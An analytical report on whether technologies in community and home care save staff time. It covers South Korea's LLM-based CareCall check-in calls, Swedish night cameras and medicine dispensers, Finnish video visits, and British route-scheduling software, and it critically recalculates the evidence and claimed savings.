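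Hospital screening is different because someone is paid to read the images. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, whose first results Kristina Lång and colleagues published in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to this routine or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read the images. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and screening with AI found at least as many cancers. The trial measured the radiologists' work, but women still travelled to a clinic and a radiographer still took the images. A similar trial in a village would have to measure the time community care workers spend on home visits.

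Claims that digital tools reduce community nurses' workload often rest on what the tools' designers expect. The review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* lists a Korean web application, CARE-Net, that gives visiting nurses recommendations of health and welfare services for each patient. Its developers expected it to reduce nurses' workload, based on focus groups and a satisfaction survey.

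### How an automated check-in call works

Check-in calls are less medical than screening and closer to the daily work of social care. South Korea has used them most widely. The best-documented service, CareCall, was started by the internet company Naver during the Covid-19 pandemic to monitor people in quarantine. The original system, described in *CareCall* (2020), phoned people twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and breathing symptoms.

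Local welfare officials then asked Naver for a version that could hold a conversation. They were phoning isolated older people themselves but had too many people to call, a company executive says in The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026), a New York Times story. In November 2021 Naver rebuilt CareCall on a large language model so that it could converse freely. The process now has four parts:

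1. A member of staff at a public institution registers the person, and the system phones them, typically once or twice a week, for two to five minutes.
2. Software analyses the conversation. In the version that researchers studied in 2022, it marked meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise as positive, negative or unknown.
3. It also looks for signs of an emergency, such as chest pain, dizziness or trouble breathing, and shows any alert on a dashboard.
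4. A social worker or operator checks the transcript or recording, phones the person and, if necessary, asks local officials to step in.

The software replaces the conversation in which somebody asks the routine questions. The response remains human work.

CareCall was in 20 of South Korea's 226 municipalities in May 2022. By August 2024 it had reached 128 of them and had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* reports a similar number of users at 140 institutions in March 2025. Naver has also agreed to bring the service to Izumo, a Japanese city short of care staff, where nearly 30% of residents are 65 or older.

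### What the operators did in Seoul

The most detailed account of people's experience of automated check-in calls is *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023), which studied Seoul's 2022 test of CareCall on 301 people. It draws on interviews with five users, five operators and ten developers, and on observations of discussion groups with 14 more users. Jo was an intern at Naver's research lab at the time, and two of her co-authors worked for Naver. The Seoul users were in their 40s to 60s and lived alone, and 87% of them received the state's basic income support.

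Seoul hired 14 part-time social workers to monitor the calls. Researchers interviewed five of them, who each worked 16 hours a week and were responsible for 20 to 28 people. They said the service saved them a lot of work. One, who looked after 26 people, doubted that she could phone them all twice a week herself. She expected people to wander off the subject, so a call might last half an hour.

If all 14 operators worked 16 hours a week, Seoul paid for 224 hours a week to look after 301 people, or about 45 minutes per person. The automated calls lasted only four to six minutes per person per week. An operator with 26 people could have listened to every recording in full in under three hours a week, leaving more than 13 hours for follow-up calls, reports, team discussions or waiting.

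If she had made the 52 weekly calls herself, she could have spent 18 minutes on each in the same 16 hours. She estimated half an hour per call, which comes to 26 hours, so by her estimate the software saved 10 hours. But one user described the calls he got from public health officers as perfunctory, with only one or two questions. If a human call takes ten minutes, 52 of them take less than nine hours, and Seoul used more labour with the software than it would have without it. These are contracted hours, not timings, so they aren't enough to determine whether the software saved labour, which depends on how long the human calls would have been.

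The automated calls did not replace any human calls during the pilot. Most users already received regular calls from welfare, health or emergency officers, and these continued. Jo and colleagues attribute this partly to the pilot being short. Users therefore had more frequent contact, and the pilot created 14 extra part-time jobs.

Other municipalities gave the monitoring to their existing welfare officers. This adds no jobs but takes time from the officers' other work. Monitoring 30,000 people at Seoul's ratio would take about 22,000 hours a week, or more than 550 full-time jobs. These municipalities probably spend much less time, either because their officers look only at alerts or because Seoul hired more people than it needed.

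### False alarms and missed emergencies

The Star reports that in late 2024 the service called a 77-year-old woman while she was vomiting in her bathroom. She managed a few words and hung up, and the system alerted a social worker. She was in surgery for a hernia within hours. Social workers say the calls have flagged hundreds of emergencies.

Automated calls also raise false alarms. A supervisor of the service in Gyeonggi province explained that an older person who says "I'm so weak I'm ready to die" is often using a figure of speech. The software can't always tell, so staff phone and often find the person cheerful. In the Seoul pilot, the system treated a long-standing condition as new and kept suggesting a visit to the doctor. Naver added a memory of earlier conversations in August 2022, which should have reduced such mistakes. A loud television can still confuse the system, and it once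 generated a promise to send bags of rice to someone short of money. Somebody then has to correct the error.

During the pandemic, *CareCall* reported 0.9% false positives and a single missed case over three months. Those calls asked about specific symptoms, so the answers were easy to classify. If the same rate applied to today's calls, phoning 30,000 users once or twice a week would produce 270 to 540 false alerts a week nationwide, which is a modest amount of work. But open conversation is harder to classify than yes-or-no answers, so the true number could be far higher.

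Missed emergencies are more serious and harder to count, because they produce no alert. The developers Jo and colleagues interviewed were so unsure of the software's reliability that they decided not to sell it as a way of sending help. They feared missing even one emergency after promising detection in a contract. Many users had hoped for that service because they were afraid of dying alone.

Even if a check-in call never missed an emergency, a person could wait days for the next call. If emergencies happen at random and the calls come twice a week at regular intervals, the average wait is nearly two days. With one call a week, it is three and a half days. The woman with the hernia was lucky that the phone rang when it did. So a municipality that buys check-in calls can't safely drop its other emergency arrangements or the staff who respond to emergencies.

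### Requests that the calls bring in

Operators lose time to false alarms, and genuine requests create further work that somebody ought to do. Users in the Seoul pilot asked for lunch deliveries, an escort to the doctor and money for treatment. Users elsewhere asked for help with a broken refrigerator or fan. The operators could only sympathise and pass the requests on to the municipality, because they were temporary staff outside its social services department. One operator said of the people who needed an escort to the doctor, "I felt really bad, but I couldn't help."

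Where municipal welfare officers did the monitoring, they could sign people up for a meal programme themselves. This is better for users but adds to the officers' work. A developer worried that officers who had agreed only to check on people would also have to follow up on lunch boxes.

Some cities now use the calls to find unmet need. Bucheon, near Seoul, used automated calls to tell vulnerable residents about welfare programmes, and Smart City Korea (2026) reports a sharp increase in applications. This is a success for residents, but it creates more work for the office that processes the applications, which has probably used up any time the calls saved.

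Enrolling people takes work as well. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *The Experience of Social Workers in Big Data–Based Care Services*, held focus groups with 15 South Korean welfare officials and social workers who provide AI calls, smart speakers and activity sensors. Participants said older people's worries about privacy made it harder to find those at high risk and get them to accept the service. Poor internet access and limited digital skills also made this work harder.

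Some people who enrol don't take part. *Who is left behind?* studied 2,990 people in rural Jeongeup who had agreed to receive 12 or 13 CareCall calls each. Poorer and frailer people may find it harder to engage with the calls, and some never did. These are the people a welfare office most needs to hear from, so staff may have to spend the time saved on everyone else visiting them. Khor and Choi (2026), in *Typologies of older adult engagement with AI check-in calls*, found such varied patterns of use that they suggest assessing whether the service suits a person before it starts. That would be sensible, but it would add a step for staff.

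### What evaluations of the calls have measured

Researchers have studied the effects on older people more closely than the effects on staff. According to the ISRCTN trial registry, a randomised trial by Seoul National University was due to end in March 2026. Participants received 12 weeks of calls from a different system, built on a platform from the telecoms company SK Telecom. The listed outcomes are loneliness, well-being and perceived safety. If the calls reduce loneliness, that may justify paying for them regardless of their effect on staff hours.

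*Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* did measure caregiver burden. The program combined a smart speaker with automated check-in calls, nearly all of which were answered. The older people's depression, anxiety and quality of life improved, but their caregivers' average score on a standard burden scale fell only from 17.1 to 16.2, a change that could easily be due to chance. The caregivers had little burden to begin with (those looking after people with dementia typically score about 51), so their scores had little room to fall. The pilot also had no comparison group, and the scale measures strain rather than hours spent on care.

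The evaluation that comes closest to measuring staff time is also the least independent. Naver (2026) published a study of CareCall's "social value" by a research centre at Yonsei University. The study combined public data with a survey of institutions that had adopted the service, and aimed to measure administrative efficiency among other benefits. But the respondents had chosen to buy the service and, as with the Peterborough assistant, their estimates depend on a guess about what staff would otherwise have done.

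The same difficulty affects larger claims. *When no one calls, AI does*, an August 2026 article in the trade publication ICT&health, describes a hypothetical daily five-minute call to each of the 3.76 million people in the Netherlands aged 65 or older. These calls would take about 313,000 hours a day, or nearly 63,000 people each talking for five hours per shift, every day of the week. No Dutch government employs these callers, so software that made the calls would not free any working hours. It would provide a new service that was too expensive to offer before. Most of Korea's automated calls may also be a new service, since officials went to Naver because they could not reach everyone themselves.

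Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *A Qualitative Study on the Experience of Smart Care Technology Utilization*, note that evaluations of smart care in South Korea have focused on emergency rescues and on the money saved by replacing care staff. A fair estimate of those savings would subtract the cost of the hours people spend on monitoring, follow-up and enrolment, and would count only the human calls that had actually stopped.

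Busan, where the conversational version of CareCall first went into service, also runs a scheme that automates monitoring but leaves check-in calls to staff. Sensors in the home track sleep and daily activity around the clock, and welfare professionals call each household once a week. The city is expanding the scheme to 750 households (Busan Metropolitan City, 2026). If each call and its notes took ten minutes, the calls would take 125 hours a week, or about three full-time jobs.

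## Cameras, medicine dispensers and video visits in place of home visits

South Korea's check-in calls mostly added contacts that nobody had been making. Night cameras, medicine dispensers and video visits instead replace trips that home care workers already make, sometimes several times a day, so they also save travel time.

These tools replace a home visit only if nobody has to go to the house for another reason. A camera that replaces a 2 a.m. check can save the whole trip, but a dispenser that hands over the morning tablets saves only a few minutes if a worker is coming anyway to help with breakfast.

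### Night cameras

Some older people need someone to look in on them at night, usually because they might fall or because they feel anxious. Traditionally a night patrol drives to the house, goes in, checks that the person is in bed and tries not to wake them. Socialstyrelsen's *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study by the national welfare board, describes how three Swedish municipalities now do part of this work by camera:

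1. A care manager decides that the person needs a night check and that a camera can do it. A technician then spends 60 to 90 minutes, including travel, installing one.
2. The camera stays off until an agreed time. Someone then switches it on for between a few seconds and a minute to see whether the person is in bed.
3. If the bed is empty, the watcher waits and looks again.
4. If there is still no sign of the person, the night patrol drives to the house.

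The three municipalities organise camera monitoring differently. In one, the night patrol checks the cameras on its work phones. In another, night staff at a care home do the monitoring, which has eased the pressure on the patrol and avoids the poor connections the patrol had on the road. The third pays an outside company to do it.

Cameras save less driving when the watcher sends a patrol sooner. Two municipalities wait about 30 minutes. The third waits only 10, so a slow trip to the toilet can trigger a visit, but someone lying on the floor also gets help sooner. Call-outs ranged from about one a month for 11 people with cameras in the smallest municipality to 78 a month for 26 people in another, where the cameras still removed over 90% of the visits.

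Most camera faults have simple causes, such as a dropped connection, a pulled plug or a lamp shining into the lens. Staff in two municipalities described such problems as common. None of the three municipalities had technical support in the evenings or at weekends. When a camera fails, the patrol has to check on the client in person, and may wake them by restarting the camera at night. These extra trips also delay other clients' visits, including those for insulin.

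All three had experienced failures of many or all cameras at once, for example after a power cut. Night staff said they generally couldn't call in extra colleagues when the cameras failed, so they worked faster and decided which clients could wait.

A camera also saves little work when a client is often out of bed at night. One home care manager said that if a client walks around eight or ten times a night, the patrol has to go there anyway.

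### Medicine dispensers

The dispenser in all three municipalities holds a roll of pre-packed pouches, each containing one dose. At the set time it releases a pouch, already cut open, and signals to the patient. If the patient doesn't remove the pouch in time, the machine locks it away and alerts staff, who usually phone first and send someone if necessary. A worker refills the machine every two weeks.

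The dispenser saves no visits at first, because for about two weeks a worker still comes at medicine time to make sure the patient can use it. The patients received an average of 2.5 doses a day, so attending every dose would take about 35 visits.

According to the municipalities' statistics, patients removed the pouch on time in more than 99% of cases, but the machine can't detect whether they swallowed the tablets. Staff in all three municipalities had found patients who were not taking their medicines as prescribed, and some had found unopened pouches in patients' homes.

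Dispensers broke down less often than cameras. They have a battery for power cuts, and the supplier's support line can fix some faults remotely at any hour. But pouches do jam, and a worker then has to go to the house. A nurse described a more serious failure in which a machine stopped without raising an alarm, and the patient went three days without important medicine.

Some dispensers add work from the start. Two of the interviewed patients had managed their own medicines before they got the machine. For them, it replaced no visits and added two refill visits a month. One nurse thought many of her patients could manage with a simpler reminder device.

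### How much time the Swedish municipalities saved

Socialstyrelsen looked for municipalities that had used both cameras and medicine dispensers steadily for some time. Six met its criteria, and three of them volunteered. The three have between 15,000 and 60,000 residents and use both tools more than the average Swedish municipality. Each reported figures for one typical month in 2024, many of which were estimates. The researchers also interviewed 59 staff, eight clients and eight relatives.

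The results below are for each person with the device. Freed hours include both visits and travel.

| Per person per month | Municipality A | Municipality B | Municipality C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Night cameras** | | | |
| People with a camera | 11 | 66 | 26 |
| Visits replaced | 29.9 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Hours freed | 15 | 37 | 25 |
| Rent (SEK) | 1,786 | 979 | 1,681 |
| **Medicine dispensers** | | | |
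| People with a dispenser | 24 | 96 | 26 |
| Visits replaced | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.5 |
| Hours freed | 30 | 61 | 36 |
| Rent (SEK) | 2,278 | 2,175 | 2,495 |

The method is simple:

Hours freed = visits replaced × (minutes per visit + travel minutes per visit) ÷ 60

In municipality A, a night visit lasts 10 minutes and the implied travel time is 20 minutes, so 29.9 visits take about 15 hours. Municipality B covers a much larger area, and its implied travel time is 45 minutes, nine times the length of the visit. Dispensers free more time than cameras mainly because people take medicines more often than they need night checks.

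Socialstyrelsen acknowledges that these estimated savings are too high. None of the municipalities could separate the travel for one kind of visit from the rest of a worker's driving, so the researchers estimated an average from the shortest and longest distances between the workplace and a client's home. But most clients probably live in built-up areas, closer than this average, and workers usually drive from one client to the next instead of returning to the workplace.

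The calculation also assumes that the tool removes the whole visit. With dispensers in particular, a worker may still come to help with washing or meals, and the municipality then saves only the few minutes spent on the medicine.

The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. The middle column uses the travel time of 8½ minutes per visit from Holm and Angelsen's Norwegian schedules instead of the Swedish estimates. The last column shows the result if someone makes the trip anyway.

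| Hours freed per person per month | Swedish travel estimates | 8½ minutes of travel | No travel saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, municipality A | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Camera, municipality B | 37 | 10 | 4 |
| Camera, municipality C | 25 | 13 | 7 |
| Dispenser, municipality A | 30 | 16 | 6 |
| Dispenser, municipality B | 61 | 16 | 6 |
| Dispenser, municipality C | 36 | 16 | 6 |

The Norwegian schedules were for daytime routes, and clients visited at night live further apart, so the saving from cameras is probably between the figures in the first two columns. For dispensers, the figure in the last column is realistic whenever the patient already gets help at that hour.

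The figures for hours freed by cameras don't subtract the time someone spends looking at the picture. In municipality B, each check takes two minutes and each client is checked 60 times a month, which adds up to 132 hours a month for all 66 clients. The freed hours also correspond to one worker per visit, but Socialstyrelsen assumes elsewhere that night workers visit in pairs. Where they do, each trip saved frees twice as much working time.

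The original figures give unrealistic totals when multiplied by the number of users. In municipality B, cameras and dispensers together would free about 8,300 hours a month, or roughly 50 full-time jobs. With Norwegian travel times, the total would be 13 or 14 jobs. Interviewees who estimated how many extra posts their municipality would need without the technology disagreed widely, even within the same municipality, with answers ranging from less than one to several.

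### What the devices cost

In the cost tables, an hour of a home care worker's time costs about SEK 320 to 360, including employer contributions, so a camera's monthly rent equals three to five hours of work. The cameras free at least nine hours per person even with short travel times, so they probably pay for themselves if they work and the client sleeps through most nights.

A dispenser's rent equals the cost of six or seven hours of work. If it replaces whole visits, the savings are well above the rent. If the worker has to come anyway, it saves about six hours, and the municipality roughly breaks even or loses a little. Who gets a dispenser therefore affects the budget more than its price does. One of the municipalities is reluctant to give dispensers to people who already have a visit at medicine time. Another does so because it thinks patients benefit from managing their own medicines.

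Socialstyrelsen also calculated what the municipalities would spend on night checks if they made all of them in person. Municipality A would spend SEK 132,120 per client a year, compared with SEK 73,405 with its current cameras. The corresponding figures are SEK 335,025 and SEK 147,812 in B, and SEK 221,147 and SEK 164,463 in C.

The 56% fall in cost in municipality B is too large to be right, because only 38% of its clients have cameras and the rest still need their visits. The cost with cameras fits only if clients without cameras receive 30 visits a month, but the calculation for visits alone gives everyone 45. With 45 visits, the cost with cameras would be about SEK 217,000, a fall of 35%. The dispenser tables have a similar fault, since fuel costs in municipality B rise by 80% even though machines replace some of the driving.

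The sums for the other two municipalities are consistent, and imply annual savings of about SEK 107,000 per camera in A and SEK 185,000 in C. *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations and its effects on health* (Richardson, Ehn and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by the city of Gothenburg of SEK 71,000 per user. That figure is several years older, and prices have risen since, and a dense city with short drives should also save less than a rural municipality.

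These sums are mostly the value of freed working time, not cuts in spending.

### What happened to the freed time

Socialstyrelsen asked staff and managers what they did with the time saved and sorted the answers into four patterns. Staff numbers stay the same in three of them, and the fourth is hypothetical.

| Use of freed time | Amount of care | Pace of work | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time for existing clients | Same | Calmer | Unusual |
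| More care by the same staff | More | Same | Most common |
| Some of each | More | Slightly calmer | A few examples |
| Pure relief, such as shorter working hours | Same | Lighter | None found |

One home care worker said the time saved went to other clients and staff didn't get it as time off. Most staff said their workload was about the same as before. No municipality reported clear staff cuts, and none had introduced the technology for that purpose. All three struggled to recruit, and the main effect on staffing was that they avoided hiring more people. One interviewee mentioned that staffing fell after cameras were introduced, but it was unclear whether the cameras had caused this.

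These answers are more convincing than the calculated hours because they come from people who would have noticed losing colleagues. They also help explain why the hours don't convert directly into jobs. A team needs enough people for its busiest period, and cameras that free time at 3 a.m. don't help with the morning rush. A night patrol also needs enough people to cover its area and support each other, however few visits it makes. Dispensers may be more useful than cameras in this respect, because they take medicine rounds out of the morning peak. They also reduce the need for workers with special authorisation to handle medicines, who can then work where their training is needed.

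A service that has filled all the freed time with new clients no longer has enough workers to return to visiting everyone in person when the technology fails. Some interviewees said they had enough regular staff for this and others said they didn't. A municipality that keeps spare capacity as a backup is safer but saves less, and the calculated hours don't account for this.

Alarms also add to the planned work. None of the three municipalities had a separate team to answer them, and workers had no time set aside to do it. A worker on a tight schedule who spends ten minutes fixing a dispenser is late for every client after that.

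### What clients gained and lost

Socialstyrelsen calls a tool resource-efficient only if it uses fewer resources and the client's care is at least as good. A check that uses fewer resources but leaves someone frightened or without medicine does not meet this definition, even if other clients benefit.

Many people preferred the technology. Night visits wake clients, and some people with dementia are scared by strangers in their bedroom. Night staff said that some clients with cameras had pretended to be asleep during an unexpected visit and later said they had been terrified. Relatives also said that night visits disturbed clients' sleep. Patients with medicine dispensers liked not having to wait for a worker, and one preferred the machine "because it always comes on time". Taking doses on time also matters medically, for example in Parkinson's disease. Patients could take doses out in advance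 and leave home for the day, although some needed help from staff to do this.

For other people, the device couldn't replace everything the visit provided. Some want company or reassurance at night, and for some the home care worker is the only visitor. A camera shows whether someone is in bed but not whether they are ill. People with dementia may accept a camera at first and later cover or unplug it because they no longer understand what it is for.

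Most clients eventually need more help than the device can give, so the labour saved on each person is temporary. Someone has to notice when a client reaches that point, which is harder with fewer visits. Care managers formally reviewed night checks only every one or two years, and in between they relied on staff, relatives and clients to report changes.

There is little evidence on clients' experience. Only four of the 16 interviews with clients and relatives were about cameras, because the researchers couldn't recruit more people. Municipal staff handed out the invitations, so they may have picked satisfied clients. Participants also had to talk by telephone, which would have been difficult for many people with advanced dementia, the group for whom staff reported the most trouble. Clients had only limited freedom to refuse a camera and keep their visits. Socialstyrelsen thinks that a free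 choice between the two would give better care, but it would save fewer hours.

These results aren't representative of Sweden as a whole. Municipalities with few users probably save less, since they still have to train staff, arrange support and organise an alarm response. In Socialstyrelsen's national survey, most municipalities that had introduced the tools thought the economic effect was positive, though 12% of those with dispensers thought it was negative.

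### Video visits in Finland

Finland has made more use of video visits. The client gets a tablet, and a nurse in an office calls at an agreed time. The connection opens automatically, so the client only has to sit in front of the screen. The nurse checks how the client looks, whether they are eating and whether they have taken their medicine, and may guide them through heating a meal or measuring their blood sugar.

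Helsinki made 2.5 million remote home care visits in ten years, an average of nearly 700 a day, and now has about 1,000 remote clients, according to the City of Helsinki's *2.5 million remote home care visits carried out in Helsinki*. Remote care is the city's first choice for residents who are starting to need support, but every remote client also receives home care in person, so video visits replace only some of each client's visits. The city also says that remote care makes it easy to change the number of daily check-ins, so some of the 2.5 million were probably extra contacts that no one would have made in person.

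Helsinki is ahead of the rest of the country. Remote contacts made up about 4% of all Finnish home care contacts in 2022.

Western Uusimaa wellbeing services county's *Remote home care promotes the independent lives of older people* (2023) describes the work of a practical nurse in Vihti, northwest of Helsinki. The county runs health and social care in the region. The nurse makes about thirty contacts per shift, averaging ten minutes each.

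Thirty contacts is three times the number of clients on an average Norwegian shift, but those visits were twice as long and included physical care. A fairer comparison uses the same ten-minute conversation:

| Minutes of working time per contact | Video visit | Visit in person |
|---|---|---|
| With the client | 10 | 10 |
| Travel, including parking and getting in | 0 | 8½ |
| Records and other work | 5 | 5 |
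| Total | 15 | 23½ |

The five minutes of other work per video visit is the time left for each contact, assuming a shift of seven and a half hours. The travel and record-keeping times for in-person visits come from the Norwegian schedules. On these figures, a video visit takes about eight or nine minutes less than an in-person visit, a saving of a little over a third. The saving would be larger in places with longer drives.

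Follow-up visits use up some of the time saved. If the nurse has doubts about a client, she asks a colleague on the road to visit. Each of these visits takes about 23½ minutes, so video stops saving time if more than about one contact in three leads to one. That rate seems unlikely for routine checks but more plausible for people who have just come out of hospital or whose condition is changing quickly, and for them the video visit may only add a step. Staff also have to show clients and relatives how to use the tablet.

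Both Finnish accounts come from the services themselves, and neither compares clients' hours of care before and after video visits began. They show that the method works on a large scale, but not how many trips it has saved. Many of the clients in Vihti also have a dispenser, and the remote nurse monitors whether they take their medicine on time. If the same avoided trip is counted for both the dispenser and the video visit, the combined saving is smaller than the sum of the two.

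### Is it safe to remove the visit?

The research on safety is weak, and little of it tests the exact change municipalities are making. Richardson and colleagues searched for studies published between 2005 and 2020 that compared digital night monitoring with standard care for people aged 50 or over. They found five and rated all of them at high or critical risk of bias.

Two of the studies measured harm. One followed 92 nursing home residents in the United States for 15 months, and the other followed 53 Americans with dementia who had family caregivers. Neither found a difference in injuries or dangerous events, but both were too small to detect anything except a very large difference. The dementia study also compared having sensors to having no night monitoring, so it tested the effect of adding a device, not of removing a visit.

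Only one of the five studies, a Norwegian evaluation with nine older participants, followed people who lived at home and whose care service had previously checked on them in person. In the review, one study reported better quality of life, one reported better mood, and one reported lower costs. These findings are consistent with cameras being safe, but they are far too weak to show that they are.

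A much larger trial in England tested a related technology, telecare, which links alarms and sensors in the home to a monitoring centre. In *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013) followed about 2,600 people with social care needs for a year. They randomly assigned general practices to either telecare or usual care for these patients. During the year, 46.8% of the telecare group went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telecare didn't significantly change how much social care people used either.

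The English result is evidence against both large benefits and large harms from the devices, but participants received telecare on top of their usual care. A worker who still visits every day may notice a problem that a sensor misses, and this protection shrinks when the device replaces the visit.

SBU, the Swedish agency that assesses medical and social care methods, found three systematic reviews of dispensers and judged all of them to be at high risk of bias. Socialstyrelsen also wanted to compare the number of incidents with devices and with visits in the three municipalities, but they recorded incidents differently and many probably went unreported. Home visits have their own risks, since hurried workers arrive late, forget doses or hand over the wrong medicine. Without a comparison of errors with devices and errors during visits, a few alarming stories about devices can't show which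 is safer.

Errors can also last longer with a dispenser than with home visits. A worker who misses one medicine visit may be back a few hours later for the next. But a dispenser raises no alarm if the patient removes each pouch on time and puts it in a drawer. If the patient has no other home care, the worker who refills the machine may be the first to notice, up to two weeks later.

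## Scheduling software, visit tracking and performance targets

Cameras and dispensers save time by removing visits. Managers also buy software that keeps the visits but organises them differently. Route and rota software assigns workers to clients and sets the time and order of visits. Time tracking logs when each visit starts and ends, and a dashboard shows the logged figures against a target so managers can see who is behind.

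Only scheduling software can save time on its own, by shortening drives and closing gaps in the day. Time tracking adds a small task to every visit and reduces labour only if managers use the recorded times to plan better rounds or to get staff to spend more of the shift with clients.

### How software assigns visits

Most British home care providers use digital rosters, according to Townson (2025), who runs the Homecare Association, the providers' trade body. These rosters may only display a plan that a person has made, whereas optimisation software makes the plan itself.

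It needs the address, length, permitted start times and required skills for each visit, the skills and available hours of each worker, and the travel time between every pair of addresses. It then looks for the plan with the lowest score:

Score = a × travel minutes + b × overtime minutes + c × number of different workers each client sees

The service chooses the weights a, b and c. If a is 1 and c is 10, the software will send a client an unfamiliar worker whenever that saves more than ten minutes of driving. The plan also has to obey some rules:

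- Each visit has a worker with the right skills, or two who arrive together if the client needs lifting.
- Each visit starts within its permitted times.
- Start of next visit ≥ start of this visit + length of this visit + travel time.
- No worker exceeds their available hours.

Finding a short route is the easier part of scheduling. *Are nurses wasting their time on the road?*, a research briefing, lists the six possible routes for a nurse with three patients. A worker with ten clients, the average on the Norwegian shifts, has more than 3.6 million possible routes, but computers are good at this kind of problem. Researchers have used them to find the shortest walking tour of 49,687 British pubs.

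Scheduling is hard because its goals conflict. *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026) ranks the goals strictly instead of weighting them. The model first finds the plans that use the fewest additional caregivers for clients with repeated visits, and it never increases that number to reduce overtime. Among those plans, it picks the ones with the least overtime, and only then considers how well worker and client suit each other. The model assigns workers and time slots, but a service would still have to plan the driving routes.

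Visits also overrun, and a plan with no slack makes the worker late for every later visit. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Joint Optimization of Service Routing and Scheduling in Home Health Care*, chose routes and appointment times together by testing each plan against many possible days with different travel and visit times. Their plans did better than plans that assumed fixed times, but this was in computer experiments, not with real workers.

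The review *From Operations to Elderly Care Outcomes* (2026) cites work by Bennett and Erera showing that when new clients keep arriving, it is better to reserve capacity for them than to minimise immediate travel. It also cites Håkansson's finding that a service can't easily have a high share of full-time staff and avoid split shifts, in which someone goes home between morning and evening work. Clients need help getting up and going to bed, and software can't move much of that work to the middle of the day.

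### What better routes have saved

The most detailed British figures come from a trial in Bristol and Cornwall between March 2022 and May 2023. Health Innovation West of England, an NHS body, ran it with Procomp, a Finnish company that had adapted logistics software for home care. *Home Care Optimisation* (McDermott, 2024), a set of slides by the programme's manager, compares a week of existing plans with two plans made by the software. One let each visit start up to 45 minutes earlier or later. The other fixed only whether each visit happened in the morning, at lunch, at tea or at bedtime.

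| One week of visits | Existing plans | Start times move by up to 45 minutes | Only the part of the day is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 2,480 | 1,670 | 1,502 |
| Miles per visit | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.75 |
| Workers needed in the morning | 9–11 | 8–9 | 7–8 |
| Workers needed in the evening | 6–7 | 6 | 6 |
| Extra capacity | – | about 20% | about 34% |

These are modelled plans that no worker had driven. The first software plan saves 810 miles a week, or about 40 hours of driving at an average of 20 miles an hour. The week contained roughly 520 hours of care, so a 20% gain in capacity is over 100 hours. Most of that gain must therefore come from closing gaps between visits.

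The software plans also include 9% more time with clients, or 47 hours, for the same visits. The existing plans had allowed too little time for travel, so workers were cutting visits short to keep up. The software planned the full travel time, which restored the lost time to clients. A service that corrects its rota this way uses part of the saving on care it was already supposed to provide.

The savings depend on flexible start times. Clients may want breakfast at a particular time, but moving a visit by a planned 45 minutes could still be an improvement for them. McDermott found that actual start times already varied by up to four hours, and that one client had seen nine workers between Monday and Friday.

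One result from this work is now the standard British claim. The Department of Health and Social Care's press release *More familiar carers and less travel under new social care plans* (2026) cites research on six Bristol providers suggesting that sorting their visits into zones might cut driving by 65% and staff time by 35% without reducing care. Townson (2026), in *Homecare*, describes the result as one modelled scenario in which 35% fewer care workers could do the same rounds. McDermott's slides put the workforce's under-use at 35%, based on one day's data. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Ai Dimension*, a page about the same company under its new name, gives 35% as a potential increase in how fully workers are used.

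A 35% rise in the use of workers' time, a 35% cut in the number of workers and a 35% cut in total hours are different quantities. If a service uses its workers' time 35% more fully, it needs 26% less of their time to provide the same care, because 1 ÷ 1.35 is 0.74. If 35% fewer workers each do a longer round, total hours fall by less than 35%.

McDermott's slides also contain a zoning model with 10,500 visits and 7,500 hours of care. Mileage in the model falls by about two-thirds, from 13,800 to 4,700, so this is probably the scenario behind the 65%. At 20 miles an hour, the shorter drives save 455 hours, only 6% of the hours of care, so almost all of the claimed saving in staff time would have to come from filling the gaps in workers' days. Townson reproduces payroll records from one provider in which workers had to be available for up to 98 hours in a week to deliver 39 paid hours. The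 gaps can therefore be large, but many of the hours a better rota would remove are unpaid.

The supplier also reports that, among its established customers, mileage typically falls by up to 40% and use of workers' time rises by 25% or more. It does not explain how it measured these figures.

Torbay, on the south coast of Devon, has better data on home care workers' travel than on ways to reduce it. Bryant, the council's head of strategy and development, says the area's 16 home care providers overlapped, so their workers passed each other on the way to clients. The council found from travel records for May 2020 to December 2021 that workers drove 832,124 miles a year. Bryant estimates that this took 41,406 hours, assuming a speed of 20 miles an hour.

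Satalia, a company that plans delivery routes for supermarkets, analysed one provider's data and calculated that better routes could save up to 38% of the distance and 46% of the travel time. Pooling two providers' routes would save more. The council aimed for only 12%, or nearly 5,000 hours a year, which is about 96 hours a week, or two and a half full-time jobs across the whole area. The gap between the modelled 46% and the planned 12% suggests how much of a model's saving an experienced manager expects to see. Bryant wrote before the first round of new schedules, so he reports no measured result.

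He also explains why the savings are hard to achieve. Only five of the 16 providers joined the proof of concept. Each kept its records in a different IT system, and a specialist had to extract them. Planning for several providers was harder than routing a delivery lorry, and clients who like their care worker may not want to switch to one who lives closer.

### Redrawing the contracts

Scheduling software can rearrange only the visits a provider already has. If four companies each have two clients on the same street, four workers will still travel there, even if each company plans the best possible route. In Britain, where councils buy most home care from private providers, the contracts therefore limit what any scheduling tool can do.

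Townson reports that 61% of UK councils and Northern Irish health trusts bought an average of 500 hours a week or less from each provider in 2025/26. She estimates that a provider needs about 1,500 hours in one location to run efficiently. This estimate depends on the low fees that councils pay, since a better-paid provider could survive on fewer hours.

On 12 November 2026 the government announced plans to encourage councils in England to buy home care by neighbourhood, with one or two main providers in each. Councils will have no legal duty to do this. The Department of Health and Social Care expects workers to travel less and clients to see familiar faces more often. It will publish guidance and toolkits in the spring, so the plan can't have saved any time yet.

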